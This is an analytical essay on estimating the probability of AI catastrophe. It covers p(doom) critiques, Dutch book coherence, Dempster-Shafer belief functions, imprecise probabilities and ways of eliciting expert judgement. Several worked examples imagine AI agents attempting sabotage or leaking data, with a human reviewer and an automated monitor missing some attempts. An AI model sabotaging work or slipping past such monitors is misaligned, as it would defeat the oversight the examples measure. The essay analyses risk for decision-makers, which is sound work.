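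Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar worry about AI forecasters. The median estimates from the 2022 tournament are public, and forecasters with little other evidence may start from them and adjust slightly. Estimates could then converge even if nobody has learned anything about AI.

Knight wrote that nothing is absolutely unique. He thought the manufacturer could count how many factory extensions succeed, though he doubted that anyone would act on the answer. He also wrote that a reference class could be built from one person's judgements across many different situations, as a forecaster's track record is. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept a track record as justification for forecasts of extinction. They argue that if a brilliant election forecaster predicted that aliens would land within a year, the forecaster's record on elections would not persuade anyone. They also argue that exaggerating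 very rare risks barely worsens a forecaster's score.

### Are the guesses too high?

If estimates of extinction risk from AI are guesses, they could be too high or too low, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to be too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. They add that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause in the AI safety community. Forecasters have a similar problem, since many of them are close to effective altruism. A few elections would reveal a bias shared by election forecasters, but there is no comparable way to detect one about extinction.

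Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push estimates up. Because the logarithmic rule penalizes low forecasts so heavily when the event happens, they think an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range. But under any proper scoring rule, her best answer is the probability-weighted average of her range. If she gives a 90% chance that the risk is 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is 5%, that average is about 0.5%, which is fifty times her median but well below the high end. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may be closer to what people intuitively mean by a "true belief". However, 0.5% is also the fair betting price for someone with her beliefs, so the scoring rule hasn't inflated her estimate.

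*Eight reasons* gives a more convincing reason to expect high guesses, which it calls "humility bias". Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might give a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because 1% would seem overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. The essay also lists biases that would make estimates too low, such as a tendency to assume that things will stay as they are.

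Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they find the reasons less persuasive and don't discuss them. They say that people who want governments to restrict AI have to justify their numbers, and that nobody is using low estimates to restrict anyone's freedom. This burden of proof may be fair in a political debate, but it doesn't help determine whether the estimates are too high.

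### Everyone who acts is betting

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey thought Keynes gave up on numbers too easily. In a review of an earlier book by Keynes, Ramsey (1922) compared him to a surveyor who cannot see a mountain through the mist and therefore gives it a "non-numerical height". The comparison assumes that a true probability exists, as the mountain's height does, and it's not obvious that this holds for human extinction from AI. In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey (1926) avoided this problem by measuring people's beliefs instead. For example, someone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run, and would stay at home if they doubted it enough.

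Governments make bets like this too. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. Judged only by expected cost, the restriction is worth it if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2%. A government that understands this and still refuses is acting as if the chance is lower, even if its officials insist that nobody can know the chance. Keynes would have accepted this description of the government's behavior but denied that the implied probability was based on any knowledge.

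However, the decision reveals much less than a probability. The government would refuse whether it put the probability at 0.1% or at one in a billion, and it might refuse even at 5% if it thought the restriction wouldn't work. De Finetti could get an exact number from a bet only because he required people to name one price at which they would either buy or sell. Someone who knows very little might pay at most $1 for a ticket worth $100 if an event happens, and refuse to sell the same ticket for less than $30. No trader could exploit those two prices, which is one reason some people prefer to state a range.

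If someone does name single prices, the Dutch book argument says that they must fit together. The panellist in the sabotage example lost money because her probabilities didn't add up. Conditional probabilities have to fit together too. Suppose a hospital's head of security gives these estimates for the coming year:

- a 10% chance that hackers get access to the hospital's AI agent
- a 50% chance that the agent leaks patient records if they do
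- a 2% chance that hackers get access and the agent leaks

A trader can make three deals with her at prices that match her estimates. First, he sells her a ticket for $5 that pays $50 if the hackers get in. Second, he sells her a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if the agent then leaks, refundable if the hackers never get in. Third, he buys a ticket from her for $2 that pays $100 if the hackers get in and the agent leaks.

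If the hackers stay out, she gets her $50 refund but loses $3, because she paid $5 and received $2. If they get in and nothing leaks, the first ticket's $50 payout covers the cost of the second ticket, and she still loses $3. If the agent leaks, she also collects $100 but owes it to the trader, so she again loses $3. She can avoid this loss only by making the third estimate equal to the product of the other two, which is 5%.

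### Coherent people can be wrong

The head of security can fix her estimates without learning anything about hackers. She could raise the third to 5%, or keep it at 2% and lower the second to 20%. She can't use the Dutch book argument to choose between these changes.

An example from Knight shows that coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. An urn contains three red balls for every black one. One man knows this, while another knows only that there are balls of both colours, and so has to act as if the chances were equal. Both men's probabilities are coherent. Suppose the second man sells the first a ticket for $60 that pays $100 if the next ball is red. He thinks he has made a good deal, and he might win, but if they keep playing he will lose an average of $15 per ticket.

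Ramsey treated consistency and truth as separate matters, and suggested judging a habit of forming beliefs by how often it leads to the truth. If someone always infers that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, their confidence should match the share of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome, and finding that share requires a record of toadstools. Although Ramsey argued that everyone has probabilities, he thought that good ones had to match frequencies, and nobody has a frequency for human extinction caused by AI.

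### What a number is for

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, argued in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that numbers let people see where they disagree, reason about unfamiliar events and hold each other to account. This argument doesn't depend on anyone knowing the true chance of extinction. A word like "negligible", which Narayanan and Kapoor use, can mean very different things to different readers.

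In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both would be more worried if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise the estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise the estimate only to 10.2%. The two therefore expect very different things in the near future, and arguing about those would be more productive than arguing about extinction.

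The first person's numbers are incoherent. A 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe after it imply an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, but this person said one in a million. In a way, the mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the person had only said "negligible" and "more worried".

Hickman also points to Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In the weeks before it, some commentators wrote that Russia would not or probably would not invade. The Metaculus forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February. A reader following the forecast would have had a clearer warning than one trying to reconcile the commentary. But countries have invaded each other many times, and everyone found out within weeks who was right. The example shows that forecasts of an unusual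 event can respond well to evidence, but not that a 3% forecast of extinction is better than a 0.3% one.

As for accountability, Hickman says that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserve less trust when they dismiss AI as hype. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful and that success with some is evidence of skill with others, but they don't think this skill carries over to forecasting extinction. They also doubt that numbers make communication clearer. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, while Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower.

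### A data leak compared with extinction

The case against unsupported probabilities is much weaker for failures that happen repeatedly. Suppose a company has records of 2,000 deployments of an AI agent, and the agent leaked confidential data in 14 of them (0.7%). The agent could send email outside the customer's organisation in 300 of the deployments, and it leaked data in 9 of those (3%). It leaked data in 5 of the other 1,700 (0.3%). The company still has a reference class problem, because it has to decide which group a new customer belongs in and whether records from older models apply to a newly released one.

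The difference is that the company can discover its mistakes. If one analyst predicts leaks in 5% of deployments and another predicts 0.5%, then a hundred new deployments without a leak favour the second analyst by about 100 to 1. This ratio assumes the deployments are independent. If they all use the same model, one successful trick might work on all of them, so a hundred clean deployments would be weaker evidence.

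Experience helps little in judging forecasts of extinction, because survival is the only outcome anyone could observe. Ten years of survival would favour a forecast of a 0.1% chance of extinction in that decade over a forecast of 10% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.11 to 1.

Many AI safety failures fall between these two. An AI-enabled attack that shuts down a national power grid would be new, but hackers have attacked grids before and engineers know how grids fail. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that uniqueness is a matter of degree. They object to extinction estimates because the evidence is so poor, and they don't rule out that this could change.

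### Does the conclusion about policy follow?

The first two premises mostly hold. The Bayesian argument doesn't challenge them, because it shows how to keep probabilities consistent but provides no evidence for them. The third premise is too strong if it means that every guess is as good as any other. Experts can learn something from how models behave in tests, even if the tests fall well short of a reference class. That evidence might justify taking the risk of extinction seriously, but it can't justify choosing 10% over 3%, so governments shouldn't treat either figure as a measurement.

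Uncertainty about the risk doesn't by itself justify rejecting restrictions on AI development. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay, pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions are likely to increase existential risk. That is itself a claim about probabilities, and Hickman asked how large the increase would be. Englander didn't argue for restrictions. He was happy with Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal that governments choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether those policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

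A government would also need to know how much a given restriction would reduce the risk. Another reader noted that p(doom) doesn't measure this, and that it's hard even to define what the risk would be if nobody did safety work, since companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them.

If the fourth premise, about legitimacy, means that governments need a well-founded probability before they impose costs, it rules out too much. When Keynes wrote that nobody could calculate the chance of a European war, Britain was already rearming at its taxpayers' expense. Another reader of the essay imagined national security experts giving a 5% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons within the year. No sensible government would ignore them just because the number was unscientific.

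Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that Britain's case for rearming rested on German rearmament, which anyone could see, rather than on a probability. That seems right, but advocates of restricting AI can argue the same way, from test results, incidents and reasons to expect more capable systems to be harder to control. Reasonable people can reject that argument, but they can also reject the view that the risk is low enough for companies to keep developing AI. Most of the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. Whether a state needs a better justification for restricting AI than for allowing it is a political question that a more reliable estimate of p(doom) wouldn't answer.

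## Would a range or a measure of ignorance serve better than one probability?

Keynes and Knight thought some kinds of uncertainty were impossible to calculate. Since then, statisticians and philosophers have developed ways to describe such uncertainty with more than one number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends one of these methods to policymakers. He argues that the uncertainty about AI catastrophes is mostly ignorance, which a single probability hides.

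### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn imagines that you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Because two faces are blank, at most four have stars, so the Plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. The gap between the two values comes from the three faces you haven't seen.

You might put the probability of a star at 1/3, because a third of the faces you have seen have one. That assumes stars are equally common on the hidden faces. If you instead give each hidden face an even chance of having a star, the probability is 5/12, or about 42%.

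Belief, in this technical sense, measures the strength of the evidence for a claim. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder. Your Belief in the man's guilt is 80%, but your Belief in his innocence is zero, not 20%, because if the witness is unreliable, the accusation is no evidence either way.

Lohn suggests describing an expert's view with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there will not (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, with a star in place of a catastrophe, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C and Plausibility is 1 − N. Lohn converts a triplet to a probability by leaving out the ignorance:

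p = C / (C + N)

Very different triplets can therefore produce the same probability. Experts with the triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would both say "25%". The first claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely, with a Plausibility of 25%. The second has almost no evidence either way, so the Plausibility is 99.7%.

However, the second expert's 25% depends on a tiny difference between C and N. If both were 0.002, the formula would give 50%. In a footnote, Lohn compares ignorance to starting from even odds, but splitting the second expert's ignorance evenly would give 49.9%, not 25%. The expert reaches 25% only by assuming that the missing evidence would split between C and N in the same ratio as the four-thousandths available.

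Lohn also applies triplets to the Forecasting Research Institute's study, in which the skeptics put the risk at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. The skeptics could have had the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], in which case they would have agreed about the evidence for catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it. Lohn doesn't think they did, since their stated reasons suggest that they disagreed about both. Nobody asked the groups about this, though two extra questions might have settled it.

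The computer scientist Judea Pearl doubts that Belief is a good basis for decisions. In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), he argues that it is the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which can be far from the probability that the claim is true. Someone repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, not how likely the evidence is to rule out every other explanation. Similarly, a company deciding whether to buy a safeguard can't do much with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, because neither is a fair betting price.

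Belief is the right measure for a few questions. In an email to other researchers, *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions* (1999), Pearl describes a teacher who hates working on Tuesdays and will talk his way out of a Tuesday class if the school has any alternative. The teacher wants to know the chance that the school will have no alternative. A regulator who can withdraw an AI system only after proving it dangerous might ask a similar question.

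### Combining experts who disagree

If several experts give triplets, someone has to combine them. The usual method is Dempster's rule, named after the statistician Arthur Dempster, which assumes that the experts have independent evidence. An analyst multiplies their numbers together, discards the combinations that contradict each other, and scales up the rest so that they add to one:

K = C₁N₂ + N₁C₂

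C = (C₁C₂ + C₁I₂ + I₁C₂) / (1 − K)

N = (N₁N₂ + N₁I₂ + I₁N₂) / (1 − K)

I = I₁I₂ / (1 − K)

K is the conflict, the total weight of the contradictory combinations. In Lohn's example, one expert gives catastrophe a 15% probability and another gives it 20%. If neither admits any ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying their weights gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is the conflict. Dividing 0.03 by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 gives a combined probability of catastrophe of 4.2%.

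This is lower than either expert's estimate because Dempster's rule treats each figure below 50% as further evidence against a catastrophe. That makes sense if both experts started from even odds. But suppose they both started at 1%, and independent evidence raised one to 15% and the other to 20%. Bayes' rule would then give a combined probability of 81%. Applying Dempster's rule to the study's figures of 0.1% for the skeptics and 25% for the concerned group, again with no ignorance, gives 0.03%, which implies that hearing from the concerned group should make the skeptics less worried.

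The conflict K isn't a good measure of disagreement either. Two experts who both said 15% and assigned nothing to ignorance would have a K of 0.255, only slightly less than that of Lohn's pair.

The computer scientist Ronald Yager proposed adding the conflict to ignorance instead of discarding it. For Lohn's pair, this gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%. Both methods depend heavily on what the experts meant by the 85% and 80% they did not assign to catastrophe:

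| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Belief and Plausibility, Dempster's rule | Belief and Plausibility, Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 32% and 100% | 32% and 100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | 4.2% and 4.2% | 3% and 32% |
| The same certainty, from experts the analyst considers 30% reliable | 7.8% and 58% | 7.6% and 59% |

An analyst who knows only that the experts said "15%" and "20%" cannot tell which row applies. The experts may also have read the same papers, in which case their evidence is not independent. For such cases, Lohn suggests a different method, logarithmic pooling, which is closer to averaging. For the experts in the last row, it gives a Belief of 5.2%.

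The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, retell his example of two doctors examining the same patient. One is 99% sure of meningitis, the other is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. Because a tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, Dempster's rule makes it certain. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) points out that the result would be the same however small a chance the doctors gave the tumour. Belief and Plausibility would both be 100%, so someone who saw only the result would think no ignorance remained.

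Glenn Shafer, who developed Dempster's work into a general theory of evidence, replied that this is the correct answer if both doctors are infallible, because each has ruled out the other's preferred diagnosis. Ordinary Bayesian updating would give the same result. Real doctors make mistakes, so Shafer recommended moving some of each doctor's weight to ignorance before combining their opinions.

Cohen (2013), in *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions*, tried this on an example with the same numbers. In the doctors' case, moving 1% of the first doctor's weight and 2% of the second's reduces the tumour from 100% to 1.3%, while meningitis gets 66% and concussion 32%. Meningitis is now about twice as likely as concussion because the analyst trusts the first doctor one percentage point more than the second. If the analyst moves 29% and 30% instead, the two diagnoses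 are roughly equally likely. Cohen also objects that Shafer's theory requires the analyst to judge the doctors' reliability without considering what they said. Most people would take such a sharp disagreement as a sign that at least one of them is unreliable.

*Zadeh Example*, a demonstration written for a statistics package, avoids the problem by assuming only that at least one doctor is right. Meningitis and concussion then get 98% between them, with no preference for either. This answer seems sensible, but the analyst has to choose a different assumption about how the doctors might be wrong. For AI catastrophes, analysts have no record of experts' successes and failures to help them choose.

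### A set of probabilities

Another approach is to keep ordinary probabilities but use a set of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have coherent probabilities that fit the evidence. The lowest and highest figures for an event are its lower and upper probabilities. The statistician Peter Walley developed the most influential version, which is based on betting. In the De Cooman slides, *Imprecise probabilities*, the lower figure is the most a person would pay for a bet and the upper figure is the least they would sell it for. The cautious bettor who would pay at most $1 for a $100 ticket and sell it for no less than $30 therefore has a lower probability of 1% and an upper probability of 30%.

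For example, suppose a company expects its AI agent to attempt sabotage once this year. It knows from past tests that its human reviewer misses 10% of attempts and its automated monitor misses 20%. The chance that both miss the attempt depends on how their mistakes are related. It is zero if the monitor catches everything the reviewer misses, and 10% if the monitor misses all of it too. If their mistakes are independent, the chance is 2%, but the company would have to assume independence, because it has no evidence about how the mistakes are related. Its lower probability is therefore 0% and its upper probability is 10%.

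Belief and Plausibility can't fully represent this case. Pearl gives a similar example in which someone knows the probabilities of two events but nothing about how they are related. He shows that no assignment of Beliefs matches all the bounds.

People often seem to care about this kind of ignorance. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow ones in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also rather bet against red than against blue. No single probability for blue can explain both preferences, but a range from 0 to 2/3 can if people dislike bets with unknown odds. Some economists think people are just suspicious of anyone who offers them such a bet.

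A range can fail to determine a choice. Suppose successful sabotage would cost the company $4 million, and a third check that catches everything the first two miss costs $150,000. The check is worth buying if the chance that both miss is above 3.75%. Some members of the committee put the chance above that figure and others put it below. The company could follow the most worried member, but that would be an extra rule that the evidence doesn't require.

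The philosopher Adam Elga argues that this indecision can make people miss a guaranteed profit. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias, so your probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1. Someone offers you a bet that loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails. Its expected value is anywhere from −$10 to $15, so you may reasonably decline. You may also reasonably decline a second bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. But taking both bets would have made you $5 however the coin landed. Some defenders of ranges have proposed decision rules that forbid refusing both bets. Elga has accepted that the rules do this, but they have odd results in other cases.

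### When learning widens the range

New evidence can turn a single probability into a range, an effect philosophers call dilation. Suppose a manager has good reason to believe there is a 10% chance that the company's agent will cause a sabotage incident this year. The manager can check whether the agent's written reasoning is unusually short. Half the agents that cause no incident write short reasoning. Among agents that cause one, the share could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

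Bayes' rule gives a probability between 4.3% and 15.1% whether the reasoning is short or long, so the manager knows in advance that looking will replace 10% with a wide range. The $300,000 safeguard from the earlier sabotage example is worth buying if the probability is above 7.5%. At 10%, the manager should buy it, but after looking, the range extends both below and above 7.5%, so the choice is undetermined. This is strange, because someone with a single set of probabilities never expects free information to make a decision worse.

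Defenders of ranges reply that each committee member has updated correctly. The members disagree about whether short reasoning is a good or bad sign, and this disagreement didn't matter until they saw the reasoning. That explains the wider range, but the manager still has to decide about the safeguard. Someone who treated all values from 20% to 80% as equally likely would use the average, 50%, and stay at 10% whatever the agent's reasoning looked like.

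Very wide ranges have the opposite problem. Suppose the manager starts with a range of 0 to 100% for the claim that the agent is safe, then sees a test result that is 100 times more likely if the agent is safe than if it isn't. The range stays at 0 to 100%, because no amount of this kind of evidence can move the committee members at 0 or 100%. A starting range of 1% to 99% would have moved to about 50% to 99.99%. Walley accepted that someone who starts with complete ignorance learns nothing, and recommended starting with a slightly narrower range.

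### One distribution over the frequency

Many statisticians think ordinary probability can already express ignorance, as when the expert on the sabotage panel spread her probability over incident rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. The decision determines whether her average is enough or the whole spread is needed.

Two hypothetical agents each have a 10% chance of causing an incident at a company this year. Thousands of deployments show that Agent A causes incidents at 10% of companies. Agent B is new. There is a 50% chance that it never causes incidents and a 50% chance that it causes them at 20% of companies.

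A single company that uses one of these agents for a year needs only the average. An incident would cost $4 million, so the expected loss is $400,000 with either agent, and the $300,000 safeguard is worth buying in both cases. A range of 0 to 20% for Agent B would needlessly leave this choice undecided, because the company has a probability for each possibility.

The whole distribution matters when many companies use the same agent. An insurer that covers 20 companies should expect two incidents with either agent. But suppose five incidents would bankrupt it. If incidents at different companies are independent once the agent's frequency is fixed, the chance of at least five is about 4% for Agent A and 19% for Agent B. Agent B is also more likely to cause no incidents (51% compared with 12%).

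It also matters when the company can learn something before deciding. If the 20 companies get through a year without an incident, the estimate for Agent A hardly changes, while the estimate for Agent B falls from 10% to about 0.2%. A test that revealed whether an agent ever causes incidents would be worth nothing to a single company for Agent A but up to $150,000 for Agent B, because there is a 50% chance it would save the company from buying a $300,000 safeguard it didn't need.

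Supporters of ranges can ask where the two 50% chances came from. If someone knows nothing about Agent B, any distribution, even a broad one, adds information they don't have. If they treat every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely, their average is 50%. If they treat every order of magnitude from one in a million to 100% as equally likely, their average is about 7%. Both seem like reasonable ways to express ignorance, but they would lead to different decisions about many safeguards. Lohn likewise objects that the shape of such a distribution is rarely justified.

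This is a good reason to try several distributions and see whether the decision changes, but a weaker reason to refuse to choose one, because the company still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard. Experts also rarely know nothing, since they have usually seen how similar agents behave, even if they disagree about how similar those agents are.

### What to ask experts for

Lohn's proposal is the easiest to try. Policymakers would still ask for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers would help a reader distinguish an expert who says "1%" because there are good reasons to expect safety from one who says it because nobody has shown any danger. Pearl, despite his objections, thinks Belief and Plausibility are a rich language for describing evidence. Lohn acknowledges that experts have more practice with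 probabilities, so their answers to the new questions could be less accurate. It is hard to imagine anyone reliably distinguishing a certainty of 0.001 from one of 0.003, so the answers are probably more useful as descriptions than as inputs to Dempster's rule.

A range takes only two numbers, but an expert has to explain what it covers. In the example with the reviewer and the monitor, the range of 0 to 10% is useful because it comes from one specific gap in the company's knowledge, which more testing could fill. Without that explanation, it would be as ambiguous as the sabotage panel's "5 to 20%". Experts also have little reason to keep their ranges narrow, since a range of 0 to 100% can never be wrong. The Brier score can't penalise a wide range because it needs a single probability.

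A distribution over the frequency takes more work to elicit. An interviewer might ask an expert to imagine 100 companies using the agent for a year and say how many would have an incident, then ask for a low and a high number such that the expert would be surprised if the count fell outside them. This seems worth the effort for failures that can happen many times, because the answers provide an average for one-off decisions and a spread for insurers and regulators.

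Human extinction has no such frequency, but an interviewer can ask how far an expert's estimate would move after a specific discovery, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it looked for cruxes. Suppose two experts both put the probability of extinction at 10%. The first would drop to 1% if researchers found a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems and rise to 40% if they didn't, while the second would stay at 10% either way. A government that trusts the first expert has a strong reason to pay for that research before deciding anything else.

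## Which ways of asking experts have worked where answers could be checked?

Even when a question is well chosen, the experts who answer it may copy each other, defer to the most senior person in the room, or misunderstand it. Researchers have worked on these problems since the 1950s, mostly with questions about reactors, volcanoes, diseases and politics. They could later check many of the answers, so there is evidence about which procedures help, but none of it comes from events as rare or unfamiliar as an AI catastrophe.

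### Letting experts talk without making them conform

Delphi is the oldest of the well-known procedures. The RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s, and the MIT survey of AI risks used it in 2025. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the standard version. Experts first answer alone, so that nobody anchors on the first number they hear, and write down their reasons. A facilitator then circulates a summary without names, so that an expert's reputation doesn't give their estimate extra weight. The experts revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

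In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues cite reviews in which experts' answers converged without becoming more accurate. Feedback seems to help more when it includes experts' reasons as well as their numbers. But experts who communicate only through a facilitator still find it hard to clear up misunderstandings.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the private answers but lets people talk in between:

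1. Each person researches the question and privately gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest one, and then a best estimate. The best estimate comes last so that people don't anchor on it and add a token margin on either side.
2. Participants see each other's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, in person or online. This is meant to expose different readings of the question and share evidence that only one person had.
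3. Everyone privately gives a second estimate, which reduces the pressure to agree with whoever dominated the discussion.
4. An analyst combines the second estimates with a formula. Nobody has to pretend to agree, and the disagreement stays on record.

Hanea and colleagues tested IDEA in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. One question was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Over four years, 150 participants answered 155 questions between them. Most of those who changed their answers after discussion moved towards the correct one, and people who commented and shared sources more often had better Brier scores. However, no control group answered twice without discussion, so the improvement might have come from considering the question a second time. The more active participants may also have been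 more diligent to begin with.

People gave narrower ranges after discussion, but those with narrower ranges were not reliably more accurate. An analyst therefore shouldn't give extra weight to an expert who sounds sure.

Discussion had much less effect in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies of AI catastrophe than in the tournament, even though participants spent far longer on it. One likely reason is that a single news article could settle an argument about the tournament's questions, most of which resolved within a year, but not an argument about 2100.

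The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) asks the group to agree on one answer. Experts start from a shared dossier of evidence, which should stop them relying on whatever examples come to mind most easily. Each expert then privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, followed by a median and quartiles. Starting with the limits is meant to reduce anchoring and overconfidence. The facilitator fits a curve to each person's answers, shows the curves to the group and asks people to explain the differences. Finally, the group decides what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion. Experts can then agree on an answer without giving up their own opinions, which should make them less stubborn.

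Hanea and colleagues object to consensus methods in general because the methods are hard to verify or repeat, and because groups that aim for agreement can become overconfident or polarised. If a group on the sabotage panel agreed on 12%, its members might have shared all their evidence, or one forceful person might have persuaded the others. A reader would need to see the private curves as well as the final one.

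### Testing the experts first

In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the "classical model", which tests experts and gives more weight to those who do well. The test uses seed questions from the experts' own field, whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. This is meant to stop reputation and confidence from determining whose opinion counts.

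*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains the procedure. For every question, an expert states three quantiles, which are the numbers she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. These create four intervals, to which she has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

Suppose she answers ten seed questions, and the true values fall in the four intervals 3, 2, 2 and 3 times. To measure how far this is from what she promised, the analyst calculates the relative information

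I = Σ s ln(s / p)

where p is the probability she gave an interval and s is the share of true values that fell in it.

| Interval | Expected answers | Observed answers | s ln(s / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below her 5% quantile | 0.5 | 3 | 0.54 |
| Between her 5% and 50% quantiles | 4.5 | 2 | −0.16 |
| Between her 50% and 95% quantiles | 4.5 | 2 | −0.16 |
| Above her 95% quantile | 0.5 | 3 | 0.54 |

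The total is about 0.75. Multiplying it by twice the number of questions gives a test statistic of about 15. For a well-calibrated expert, this statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which exceeds 15 with a probability of about 0.002. That probability is her calibration score. The best possible score with ten questions is 0.83, for a split of 1, 4, 4 and 1, because each interval must contain a whole number of answers.

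The chi-square approximation is poor with only ten questions, but a direct calculation also indicates that this expert was poorly calibrated. Six of the ten true values fell outside her 90% ranges. If she had been well calibrated, six or more misses would happen in only about one in 7,000 sets of ten questions.

Small differences between scores mean little. Hanea and Nane compare two experts whose answers differ only in four medians. The expert who got those four medians exactly right scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because the formula counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it. Hanea and Nane recommend treating any score above a threshold, often 0.05, as good.

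Experts could get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke added an information score. It compares the expert's distribution with one that spreads probability evenly over the whole plausible range:

Information = Σ p ln(p / r)

where r is the share of the plausible range that an interval covers. For an unknown percentage, an expert whose quantiles are 40, 50 and 60 gets an information score of 1.15. One who says 10, 50 and 90 gets 0.04.

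An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score. If the badly calibrated expert has an information score of 1.15, the product is about 0.002. A colleague with a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of only 0.5 gets 0.415, or about 200 times her weight. Calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands, while information scores differ much less, so narrow ranges rarely make up for poor calibration. The usual version also gives no weight to experts below a calibration cutoff, which the analyst chooses to maximize the combined answer's score. The final answer is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

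Most experts are poorly calibrated when tested on questions with known answers. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies in which 530 experts answered a total of 580 such "seed" questions. About three-quarters had calibration scores below 0.05. They were answering questions about their own fields, so an untested AI expert's 90% range deserves some suspicion.

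### Do the weights help?

Seed questions take time to find, and weighting all experts equally avoids the need for them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared equal weights with performance weights in 33 studies. They repeatedly calculated performance weights from 80% of a study's seed questions and tested the combined answers on the other 20%. Performance weights scored higher, again on calibration times information, in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins would be 0.001. When Colson and Cooke averaged over test sets of every size and added 40 older studies, performance weights won in 54 of 73. Cooke and colleagues later used the 80% test on 49 studies, and performance weights won in 42.

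Performance weights outperformed equal weights mainly by giving narrower answers. In the 49 studies, their average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. (A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5.) In the earlier set, performance weights roughly doubled the information score, which is like halving the width of a 90% range. That is a good trade for someone who needs a usable estimate of an ordinary quantity, but less attractive for a regulator worried about catastrophes, who may care most about the values in the tails.

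Other researchers have found weaker results. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time and predicted its answer using weights based on the other questions. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same test and found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of heads, another says 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, which gives a combined forecast of 50%. But if the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining record has an extra head, so the first expert gets four times the second's weight. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, leaving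 32% for the missing tail. The same happens in reverse when a head is left out. Over ten tosses, the weighted forecasts give the actual results a probability nearly 90 times lower than equal weights would.

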